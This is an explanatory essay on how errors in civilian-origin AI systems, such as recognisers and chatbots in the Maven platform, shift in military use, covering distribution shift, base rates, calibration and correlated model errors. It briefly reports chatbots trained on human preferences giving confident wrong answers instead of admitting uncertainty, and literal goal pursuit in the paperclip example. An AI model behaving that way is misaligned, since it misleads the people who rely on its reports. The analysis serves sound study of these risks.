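# Errors in AI Systems Moved from Civilian Use into War: Why They Change and How They Are Found and Reduced

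## What is transferred, and what counts as an error

Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in drone and satellite images, suggest targets, summarise intelligence and advise commanders. Much of this technology has civilian origins. Image recognition was developed using photographs from the internet, and military analysts use versions of chatbots that anyone can buy. All of these systems make mistakes in civilian use, many of which engineers understand well. It is harder to tell whether these mistakes become more frequent or more harmful in war, partly because armies publish so few error rates.

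Carol Kuntz raises this worry in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She writes that AI has been prone to errors in the domains where people already use it, and that the errors are likely to reappear in war, "perhaps more often and with more consequence". She adds that there has been little systematic work, inside or outside the US Department of Defense, to identify, understand and reduce them.

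A recogniser might err less often over a battlefield than over a car park and still do far more damage there. The remark about limited work is based on public information. Kuntz found no sign of department-wide measures of accuracy, though she credits some individual programmes with excellent ones, and her search would not have found classified work.

### Three kinds of transfer

Sometimes a finished model is transferred unchanged. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from pictures it scraped from the internet. The company says it holds 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media, and it has offered its services to Ukraine. Nobody has specified the exact uses, but Wood and colleagues expect them to include identifying the dead, picking out possible enemy combatants and screening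 people at checkpoints. To identify the dead, a model trained on pictures people chose to post would have to match the faces of casualties.

An army can also take only the method and use it to train a new model on military data. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform does this with images from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors along the front, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. An agreement of August 2026 made Britain the first foreign partner to get access (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The collection holds 5 million frames, and up to 12 British firms may train models on it without removing the data from the protected system, according to Mukhina (2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

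The five million frames in the Ukrainian collection amount to only roughly 23 to 58 hours of footage at ordinary playback speeds. This estimate uses the same calculation that Wood and colleagues made for a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose recogniser learned from more than 800,000 frames, or between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage. Hours are a crude measure, though, because they don't show how varied the frames are. A frame that someone picked for its odd light or angle is more useful for training than the hundred near-identical frames before it.

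Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, are transferred differently. The military buys a commercial product and builds it into its own platform. The main American case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. It has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven before a dispute between the Pentagon and the company over safeguards. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the people who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced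 Anthropic's AI*).

That freedom to switch models makes it hard to speak of a single error rate for Maven, because a test of an application running on one model is weak evidence about the same application running on another. Officials have offered little other evidence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. User preference and speed don't show how accurate the models are.

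Wood and colleagues object to criticism of "military AI" in general because one system may not have the faults of another. Bias and false matches are obvious concerns with Clearview's face recognition, but they matter much less for Primer's audio software, which searches intercepted speech for Russian words, names and weapons. If that software is poorly trained on local dialect, it might flag a harmless idiom as suspect. MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, combines several learned models that process satellite, radar and social media data, so it can inherit the faults of each. Its users may also come to trust its plain-language interface too readily. GAMECHANGER, a tool built on a language model that searches the Department of Defense's own policies, is a milder case. It mostly retrieves documents and writes little text itself, so the common objection that language models make things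 up applies less to it.

This discipline is useful, but it can be taken too far. Wood and colleagues concede in a footnote that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make the same mistakes, with the same inaccuracy, and differ only in the consequences of their output. They also acknowledge relying in places on company marketing, and they set aside the context in which an army deploys a system, which is what Kuntz's claim is about. Anyone citing evidence on that claim therefore has to name the task and the setting as well as the system.

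### Counting errors

Errors are simple to count when software sorts things into two groups. In an invented example, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are military, and a recogniser marks the ones it classes as military.

| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as military | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not marked | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

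The 495 civilian vehicles in the top row are false positives, which are reports of something that is not there. The 10 military vehicles the system missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The recogniser is about 95% accurate, since it puts 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles in the right group, but more than five in six of its reports are wrong.

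The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. In the table it is 1%. If half of 10,000 vehicles on a road were military, the same recogniser, equally able to tell the two kinds apart, would mark 4,500 military vehicles and 250 civilian ones as military. Its precision would be about 95%.

These definitions help in reading published claims. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, a figure that Antoniuk repeats. The 70% looks like recall, but it is reported without precision, so the number of false alarms could be small or enormous. True recall may also be lower, because targets that neither the software nor any soldier noticed are not counted. The phrase "help identify" does not specify how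 much of the work the software did.

Counting errors requires knowing the right answer, which in war depends on what the user is asking. Kuntz gives an example in her report and repeats it in a later CSIS commentary, *Help Wanted*. An algorithm learns to recognise enemy tanks from data on Russian tanks and becomes very good at it. Then a member of the American coalition arrives in Russian tanks. The algorithm is right if the user is asking whether the object is a Russian tank, but if the user is asking whether it is an enemy, the same output is a false positive that could get an ally killed. Her report also includes the reverse case, in which an adversary starts moving troops in school buses. The label "school bus" is then correct, but the system has missed a target.

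Errors in generated text fit the table less well. A summary of an intelligence file can contain a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no source, which is roughly a false positive. It can also leave out the one important line, which is roughly a false negative. Advice on whether to attack may have no agreed right answer, so researchers have to measure something other than correctness.

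Kuntz also distinguishes accuracy from robustness. A soldier behind a bush needs to know whether the algorithm is accurate enough to pick out this tank, and only this tank, today. A commander approving an operation needs to know whether it is robust, meaning that an algorithm that worked before will still work in a battle whose details nobody can yet specify. Kuntz thinks the Department of Defense cannot currently predict robustness for sensitive uses.

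### Where errors come from

Kuntz traces most technical errors to the training data, the algorithm's mechanism, or the user's interpretation of the result. Her military examples are mostly thought experiments, and the studies she draws on come mainly from civilian life. That is reasonable for a forecast, but the examples can't show how often an error occurs, only how it could arise.

Training data can cause errors when they differ from what the system encounters in use, a mismatch called distribution shift. Kuntz imagines a recogniser trained to find Russian units from photographs of their exercises, which took place in winter, among bare trees, with the equipment in plain view. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves and good camouflage hide the equipment. An opponent can also create the mismatch on purpose. In another of her examples, a missile always feints to the right before it strikes,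 and the defender's software learns this pattern from years of observation. Just before the war, the attacker reprogrammes the missile to feint left.

She suggests that data from several sensors would make a recogniser more reliable, since an object with the shape, metal content and heat signature of a Russian tank probably is one. That should help with leaves and camouflage, but not with the coalition partner's tanks, which every sensor would also identify as Russian.

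Kuntz notes that businesses have dealt with changing data for years by measuring the gap between old and new inputs and retraining on a schedule. Remedies like these can transfer to war along with the errors, but they may not transfer intact, because an army may never learn for certain what it hit, whereas a shop finds out fairly soon whether a customer bought what its software recommended.

Errors in the mechanism vary with the type of algorithm. Generative models hallucinate, and attempts to improve them can backfire. Kuntz cites a study of chatbots that developers had trained further on human preferences. Reviewers disliked the answer "I don't know", so the models learned to give it less often and gave more wrong answers. She recommended keeping generative AI out of targeting and firing networks until the technology improves, but letting intelligence analysts use it to screen material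 if they know the risks. Maven serves both targeting and intelligence, so whether her recommendation would exclude its chatbots depends on how each person uses them.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for the best strategy to reach a stated goal. This creates a different weakness, because the goal may leave out something the programmer took for granted. Kuntz cites a well-known thought experiment in which a factory robot told to make paperclips runs out of wire and starts tearing the bumpers off cars in the car park. An algorithm could take an order such as "kill members of the opposing military" just as literally, and she advises limits on area and duration for any algorithm of this type.

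Algorithms that feed one another are harder still to judge. Small independent errors tend to cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. In Kuntz's example, experienced soldiers label pictures of everyday objects as suspect or not suspect. Because they have served in the villages where guerrillas were most active, they label many objects as suspect, which is correct for those villages. A second algorithm uses the results to plan a patrol's search route through a village where guerrillas are rare. The patrol, tired or inexperienced, goes in expecting the worst. The error began in the data, whose base rate did not hold in the new village, and reached the soldiers through the planning software, so all three of Kuntz's sources of error can contribute to one failure.

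The user is the last of them. Users may accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Kuntz describes an experiment in which a robot led people on a tour of a building, a fire alarm went off, and smoke filled the corridor ahead. Most participants followed the robot into the smoke and ignored the marked exits beside them. Users can also be selective about which outputs they accept. Kuntz cites research on American judges who tended to accept low risk scores for white defendants and override similar scores for black defendants.

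Time pressure seems to make overtrust worse, and AI changes how much time people have. According to Stan, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. He said this while arguing that targeting is a process in which AI does not pick the targets. By his figures, the planner has a little over 14 seconds per strike. These are a vendor's figures, and others may review the plan afterwards, but a check that short could catch only the most obvious mistakes.

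No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show when an error rate has to change, and experiments on models and people can measure the change, but only for the models or participants tested. Accident reports trace one failure through software, crew and command, but records of systems in use are needed to show how common such failures are. Learning whether anyone can catch the errors in time requires trials of the methods for finding them.

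## Theory: why an error rate measured elsewhere may not hold in war

An error rate depends on both the model and its inputs, so it can change even when the model does not. Suppose a recogniser gets 2% of daytime pictures and 20% of night pictures wrong. If its developers test it on a collection that is 90% daytime pictures, they will report an error rate of 3.8%. An army that takes 70% of its pictures at night will get an error rate of 14.6% from the same recogniser, and an army that takes pictures only by day will get 2%.

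Either army could calculate this in advance because it knows the error rate for each condition and roughly how often each will occur. The problem is usually harder in war because some conditions are missing from the test, some right answers have changed, and an opponent deliberately chooses some of the conditions. Theory can't give the error rate in that case, but it establishes what has to stay the same for a measured rate to still hold, and how much of that anyone can check beforehand.

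### Four kinds of shift

Let x stand for an input, such as an image, and y for the correct answer, such as "military" or "civilian". Let p describe how often inputs and answers occur in the data for training and testing, and q how often they occur in use. The probability of an input and an answer together factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the kind of object behind it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

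In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, so q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Hodge and colleagues give the civilian examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. A loose camera mounting that blurs the picture has the same effect. The military counterpart is Kuntz's recogniser, which was trained on winter exercises and then used in a spring invasion, when leaves changed how a tank looked but not its correct label.

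In label shift, the proportions of each kind of object change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but each kind looks as it did before, so q(x | y) = p(x | y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. An army produces a label shift when it moves a tank detector from a training ground, where most vehicles are tanks, to a motorway. Lipton and colleagues expect this kind of shift where the thing to be recognised causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images, so it is a natural first model for target recognition.

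In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, q(x) = p(x), but the probability of a label given an input changes, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, so a reading of 135 became high blood pressure though the patient had not changed. In war, a building that housed naval staff may now be a school, while its roof looks the same in photographs taken from above.

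Adversarial shift can alter any of these factors, because an opponent chooses q from the set Q of changes he can make, to make the model's error as large as possible. If err(f, q) is the error of model f on data from q, the relevant figure is the maximum of err(f, q) over all q in Q. Spammers choose q this way when they reword a message until the filter lets it through. An army does so when it learns which camouflage pattern a recogniser handles worst and repaints its vehicles in that pattern.

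Several kinds of shift can occur together in war. An invasion can bring more tanks, new foliage and troops in civilian buses in the same week. Even when only one kind occurs, covariate shift and label shift call for different corrections. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times but much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Similarly, a blurred shape at the edge of a wood is more likely to be a tank once an invasion has begun. An engineer who assumed covariate shift would wrongly keep the old probability that the shape is a tank. Nor can the engineer tell from the data which assumption to make. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that nobody can verify covariate shift statistically.

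### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They asked when a model trained in one setting should do well in another, as when a spam filter trained on existing users' mail goes to a new user. With peacetime as the first setting and war as the second, their result for a model h that sorts inputs into two classes is:

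error of h in war ≤ error of h in peacetime + ½d + λ

The published version has a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples of inputs grow.

The error in peacetime is the ordinary test result, which can itself be unreliable. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) warn in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts can leave the same artefact in both. If drone footage were split this way, near-identical frames from a single flight would end up in both parts, and the test would partly measure what the system had memorised.

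The divergence d measures how much the distribution of inputs differs between peacetime and wartime, in ways that matter to the class of models in use. Any two models from the class disagree on some fraction of peacetime inputs and some fraction of wartime inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of models. Estimating d requires no labels, because two models can disagree about an image even if nobody knows what it shows. The practical way to estimate it is to train a classifier to tell peacetime inputs from wartime ones. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a scale on which the divergence is 0 if that classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates the two sets perfectly.

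λ belongs to the single model in the class that does best in both settings together, and is the sum of that model's peacetime error and its wartime error. It is zero, according to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), if both settings follow one labelling rule and the class of models contains that rule.

The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint model h*.

1. Wherever h is wrong in war, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the wartime error of h is at most the wartime error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree in war.
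2. By the definition of d, they disagree in war at most ½d more often than in peacetime.
3. In peacetime they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their peacetime errors.

Adding these up gives the peacetime error of h, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

In an invented example, a recogniser errs on 5% of peacetime images, the best available classifier tells peacetime images from wartime ones 80% of the time (which makes d equal to 1.2), and λ is assumed to be 4%. The wartime error is then at most 5% + 60% + 4%, or 69%, but it could be zero. A high ceiling is a reason to test again but not evidence that the recogniser will fail. Winter and spring photographs of the same forest are easy to tell apart, for example, so ½d alone could approach 100% even for a recogniser that ignores leaves.

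### The term nobody can measure beforehand

λ contains an error rate from the war, and working out an error rate means comparing outputs with correct answers. Before the war there are no such answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that this term usually requires at least some labelled data from the new setting, and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) still calls evaluating a term of this kind "generally impractical". An army with plenty of labelled wartime images could measure its recogniser's error on them directly and would hardly need the bound.

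Labels collected during the war are also biased, because an army that inspects what it has struck learns about the objects its system marked and much less about those it didn't mark. The army can use these labels to find false positives, but most false negatives can go uncounted. Mukundan and colleagues observe a similar problem in hiring, where employers mainly see the performance of the people they hired and so have little data on those they turned away.

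An unmeasured λ is most harmful under concept shift. Suppose a war leaves every image as it was but changes the correct answer for one image in ten. A fixed model gives a single answer to each of those images, so it is wrong about each one either before or after the change, and λ is at least 10%. But d is zero because the distribution of images has not changed, so no comparison of old and new images would reveal the problem.

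*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a related impossibility result. If some inputs never occur in the training data, two different worlds can be consistent with everything the developers observed but require opposite answers for those inputs. The training data alone can't determine which world is the real one, so no method that uses only that data can guarantee low error in both. Matching the overall appearance of the old and new data does not help, and can make λ larger. Collecting ten times as many similar peacetime images would not help either.

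The bound is hard to use even where its assumptions hold. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this general type, including the one from 2010, and found that none had been calculated in full in its original paper. For neural networks, computing d exactly is intractable. Approximations come out too low, which makes the bound look better than it is, because a classifier that fails to separate two sets of images may just be a poor classifier. They then computed four bounds that are easier to calculate on two tasks, recognising digits and classifying X-rays. They set up the tasks to be favourable, so that only the inputs shifted and every input in the new setting also had some chance of occurring in the old one. All four bounds still came out above 100% error, and so guaranteed nothing. Some became informative once they used part of the training data to set a better starting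 point for the calculation and evaluated the bound on the rest.

War is likely to violate the second of those conditions, overlap. When overlap holds, engineers can reweight the old test results, as in the day and night example. But if a vehicle type or kind of damage never appeared in the test, they have no result for it to reweight.

### When the base rate changes

Label shift permits an exact calculation. Under label shift a fixed model keeps its recall, and it keeps its false-positive rate, which is the share of civilian objects that it marks as military. Lipton and colleagues prove this in a line: the output depends on the object only through the image, and each kind of object still produces the same images. Precision has no such protection. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

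precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

A hypothetical detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Its developers test it on 100,000 vehicles, half of them military. An army then uses it on a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is military.

| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50,000 | 100 |
| Military vehicles found | 45,000 | 90 |
| Civilian vehicles | 50,000 | 99,900 |
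| Civilian vehicles marked as military | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| Share of all vehicles classified wrongly | 5.5% | 1.0% |

The detector has not changed, yet eleven out of twelve of its reports on the road are false. The bottom row bears on whether errors become more frequent in war. The error rate across all vehicles fell by four-fifths, but the error rate among the reports that an analyst or a gunner would act on rose from about 1% to about 92%. A vendor could accurately quote either figure.

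Precision drops to a half when there are 90 civilian vehicles for every military one, and many roads would have more. Friendly or civilian objects can also outnumber hostile ones in the air, as friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003. To reach 90% precision on the road in the table, with recall unchanged, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the developers would have to test the detector on about 30,000 varied civilian vehicles without a false alarm. A balanced set of a few thousand images is too small to show this, however well the detector scores on it.

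Label shift is also the easiest of the four to correct. Lipton and colleagues show how to calculate the new base rate without new labels, provided the old error rates still hold. On the road, the detector marks 1.089% of vehicles. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between recall and false-positive rate (89 percentage points) gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. An operator who knows the base rate can demand stronger evidence before accepting a report, but will then miss more real targets.

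The proviso is hard to meet when the object sought is rare. If dust on the lens had raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the same calculation would have given a base rate of 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. The method also requires that every class of object in use was present in training, so it cannot correct for a new type of vehicle. Civilian traffic also changes in war. Families fleeing in overloaded lorries do not look like the commuters in a test set, so the 1% false-positive rate is itself doubtful.

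### An opponent who reacts

An opponent can look for the cases in which a recogniser fails most often and make them more common, whereas fog is no thicker around vehicles that are hard to recognise. Suppose a recogniser is used on vehicles in 50 equally common camouflage patterns, and it misses 2% of vehicles in 49 of them and 60% in the last. Its average miss rate is about 3%, and changes in the weather might double that. An opponent who discovers the weak pattern can paint every vehicle in it and raise the miss rate to 60%, even though the 3% average was accurate when it was measured.

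Kuntz goes further with her example of the missiles that switch their feint from right to left just before the war. She classes this as poisoned data, although nobody has tampered with a file. The defender's observations were all genuine, but the attacker controlled the behaviour that produced them.

This is the worst possible shift under the bound. Flights look the same in peacetime and in war until the moment of the feint, so d is zero and a monitor that compares inputs cannot detect the change. Whenever a fixed rule correctly predicts the turn from the approach in one setting, it is wrong in the other, so λ is 100%. The failures also happen at the same time. Weather might spoil one interception in twenty, more or less at random, but a reprogrammed feint could send every interceptor the wrong way on the first night.

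Longer observation does not solve this problem. If a natural process has gone right rather than left 1,000 times in a row, a statistician can be 95% confident that it goes left less than 0.3% of the time. This inference assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the last thousand. Opponents can change their behavior at any time, and a defender's high accuracy in past engagements may make them more likely to do so. Kuntz expects such attacks to be constant, to keep changing in method, and to work better the more an adversary understands what the algorithm relies on. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists other methods of attack, including poisoning training datasets, blinding or spoofing sensors, and disabling the relays that carry data.

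This argument holds only if the opponent can find out what the software depends on, change it without too much expense or difficulty, and keep the change secret until it matters. Reprogramming a missile may be easy, but making a tank lighter or its engine cooler is not. A surprise also loses value once it is used, because the first missile that feints left gives the defender a labelled example. Past accuracy is therefore weak evidence when the software relies on habits the opponent can drop, and stronger evidence when it relies on physical properties that are hard to change.

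The defender can also plan for the switch. If an interceptor must commit to one side, a defence that picks sides at random will be wrong about half the time whatever the attacker does. Its peacetime record would be much worse than that of software that had learned to expect the right-hand feint, but the attacker would gain nothing by reprogramming the missiles. An evaluation based only on past flights would wrongly favour the software that had learned the feint.

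### When accuracy carries over

Many shifts do no harm. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) notes that a shift may hurt or help, and gives examples of how much the effect depends on the model. Moving a written character sideways typically hurts a fully connected neural network but hardly affects a convolutional one, which applies the same filters across the whole image. A shift that removes ambiguous cases should help almost any model. For example, a recogniser trained among suburban garages and delivery vans might well do better in open desert.

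Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, make the same distinction between harmful and benign shifts for models that make predictions from tables of data. Their 14 test datasets include both kinds, and they warn that alarms triggered by any change in the inputs also go off for benign changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that a change in the inputs may be benign and require no retraining if the model has learned something close to the true rule. In its simulation, a straight-line rule did well on the original data but failed on new data, where the line no longer approximated the true pattern well.

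This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether models disagree about wartime images than whether those images look different. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* defines a shift as harmful when several models that all do well on the training data tend to disagree about the new data. Such disagreement means that the training data did not determine the answer. An army could check for it without labels by training several recognisers on the same images and comparing their outputs on new ones. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since all of them would call the coalition partner's Russian tanks hostile.

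Military equipment is in one respect easier to recognise than most things civilian software has to identify, because it comes in a limited number of types that armies keep for decades. Developers can photograph a given tank from hundreds of angles, in several seasons and states of repair, and so cover much of how it will look in a war. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, accepts that algorithms can help sort masses of data if "definable signatures exist", but holds that they are reliable only in conditions consistent with their training. Taken literally, that is stricter than the theory requires, because some shifts in conditions are benign. The advantage applies to tanks and launchers, but not to a civilian pickup truck newly fitted with a machine gun or a man with something long over his shoulder.

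The most promising argument for transfer is that a system can be trained on several sensors. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each have 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the system reports a vehicle only when both detect one. If their errors are independent, recall falls to 81%, but the false-positive rate falls to one in 10,000. On the road in the earlier example, where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, precision rises from 8% with one sensor to 89% with both. An opponent would also have to deceive both sensors at once.

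Nearly all of that gain depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. A civilian lorry with a large metal body and a hot engine may set off both sensors for the same reason. If one in ten of the camera's false alarms also triggers the heat sensor, precision is only about 45%, which is far better than 8% but still leaves more than half the reports false. Kuntz favours training on several sensors but concedes that whether the data will match well enough on a given day "remains to be demonstrated systematically".

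## Theory: why the same error can do more harm in war

A recogniser whose error rate carries over exactly from civilian use can still do more damage in war. A simple formula shows why:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × harm per error

Anyone who quotes only the error rate leaves out two of the three factors, and war can change both.

### More decisions, fewer errors, more harm

Software can lower the error rate in targeting and still produce more wrong targets if it picks many more targets overall. For example, if a targeting staff picks 10 targets a week by hand and gets 10% of them wrong, it picks one wrong target a week. If new software lets it pick 200 a week with only 2% wrong, it picks four.

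Real increases may be much larger. According to *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026), AI tools allowed the Israeli military to go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. At face value, that is 730 times as many, so the error rate would have to fall to 1/730 of its old level to keep the number of wrong targets constant. The comparison probably overstates the software's effect, since an army at war looks for more targets anyway.

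Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, adds a harm that the formula leaves out. The law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths in each strike if they are proportionate to that strike's military gain. The law therefore permits more civilian harm with each new lawful target, and the total can rise steeply even if every target is correct.

The formula does not show that faster targeting is worse overall, since extra strikes might shorten a war or replace indiscriminate shelling. If software takes over existing decisions one for one, a lower error rate is a gain. The problem arises when the software adds decisions. The added ones are likely to be harder, because a staff that could manage only 10 targets a week presumably chose the clearest.

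How much harm an error does depends partly on how soon someone steps in. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. A faulty weapon that can engage one target a minute does no damage if an operator has to approve each engagement and spots the fault at once. If nobody can intervene for half an hour, it may hit 30 wrong targets. In Scharre's extreme case, the weapon continues until it runs out of ammunition. This comparison favours human approval only if the operator spots the fault, and automation bias makes that less certain.

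### How much confidence a strike requires

False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives how confident a decision-maker should be before acting when one error does more harm than the other. Let p be the probability that an object is military, C_FP the cost of striking a civilian object, and C_FN the cost of leaving a military one alone. For now, correct decisions have zero cost.

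- Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP.
- Holding fire has an expected cost of p · C_FN.

Striking is the better choice only if (1 − p) · C_FP is smaller than p · C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive and a miss are equally harmful, a classifier should label a case positive when the probability that it is positive exceeds 50%. This threshold rises to 80% if a false positive is four times as harmful as a miss, an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and to 99% if it is 99 times as harmful.

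Following the rule can also mean acting on weak evidence. Elkan points out that a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, if letting a missile through is 99 times as bad for a ship's crew as firing at something harmless, they should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile.

Software cannot work out these costs, because how many missed fighters equal one dead child is a moral and legal judgement. The costs also vary from object to object, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold. The same launcher calls for a different threshold in empty desert than beside a clinic, which is a reason for commanders to adjust the required confidence during an operation. A correct strike can also harm bystanders, and Elkan's general formula allows for this. If the deaths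 of bystanders cancel half the gain from a correct strike, the 99% threshold rises to about 99.5%.

### Calibration at the top of the scale

The rule works only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that 99% of the objects it marks as 99% certain to be military are military. *To do or not to do* (2021) explicitly requires calibrated probabilities rather than scores that only rank cases by likelihood. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

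Small calibration errors can do a lot of harm when reported confidence is close to 100%. Suppose software reports 99% confidence for objects that are military only 95% of the time, and a false positive does 99 times as much harm as a miss. If a miss counts as one unit of harm, striking 100 of these objects hits five civilian ones and does 495 units of harm, while holding fire misses 95 military ones and does 95. The army strikes because the software reports 99%, and does more than five times as much harm as if it had held fire. The same four-point error hardly matters when a false positive and a miss are equally harmful. If the software reports 52% and the truth is 48%, striking 100 objects does 52 units of harm and holding fire does 48.

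Testers need about 300 checked cases with no errors to be 95% confident that reports at this level are wrong less than 1% of the time. If only one report in 50 reaches that level, they need correct answers for about 15,000 reports to find those 300. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that combat data are scarce, and that deception and the availability of sensors skew the data that exist.

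A report also becomes less reliable when the base rate of military vehicles is lower than in the test set. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for this change, known as label shift. On a test set that is half military, 99% confidence that a vehicle is military means odds of 99 to 1. On the road from the earlier example, where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, the odds before any report are 999 to 1 against. Combining the two gives odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. To be 99% sure on that road, an operator needs a report that would have scored about 99.999% on the test set. Checking that such a score is accurate takes roughly 300,000 cases without an error.

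*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that even perfect calibration holds only on average and does not guarantee the probability in an individual case. Out of 1,000 reports at 99% confidence, ten should be wrong. All ten could be among the 50 reports from crowded towns, and the software would then be right only 80% of the time in those towns.

### One model, one mistake

The expected-harm formula gives the same result for 100 errors spread over a year as for 100 errors in one morning. If 100 drones each have a 1% chance of mistaking a new allied vehicle for an enemy, and their errors are independent, there is almost no chance that ten of them err. If they all run the same model and respond to the vehicle in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none errs and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but an army can withstand one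 such error far more easily than 100 at once. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide" because a fault in one autonomous weapon may be present in every other weapon of its type.

Each unit may still have good reason to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user, yet its correlated failures can leave the group worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

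Human mistakes do seem to vary more. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people and neural networks on the same altered pictures and measured whether they got the same ones wrong. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap. On pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, two networks of different design scored 0.711 with each other, people scored 0.331 with other people, and the networks scored about 0.07 with people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) added the missing confidence intervals to results of this kind. The gap between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between models did not.

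Recognition has improved since then. In tests for *LAION-C* (2025), a set of heavily distorted images, the best models matched or beat the best people, but the overlap between the models' errors and people's was still only 0 to 0.4. This is encouraging for human review, because a person who finds different images difficult can catch mistakes that a second copy of the model would repeat.

Checking one company's model against another's may catch fewer errors than expected, because the two models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the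 models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions.

These figures probably overstate how far the models share faults, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone, and an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

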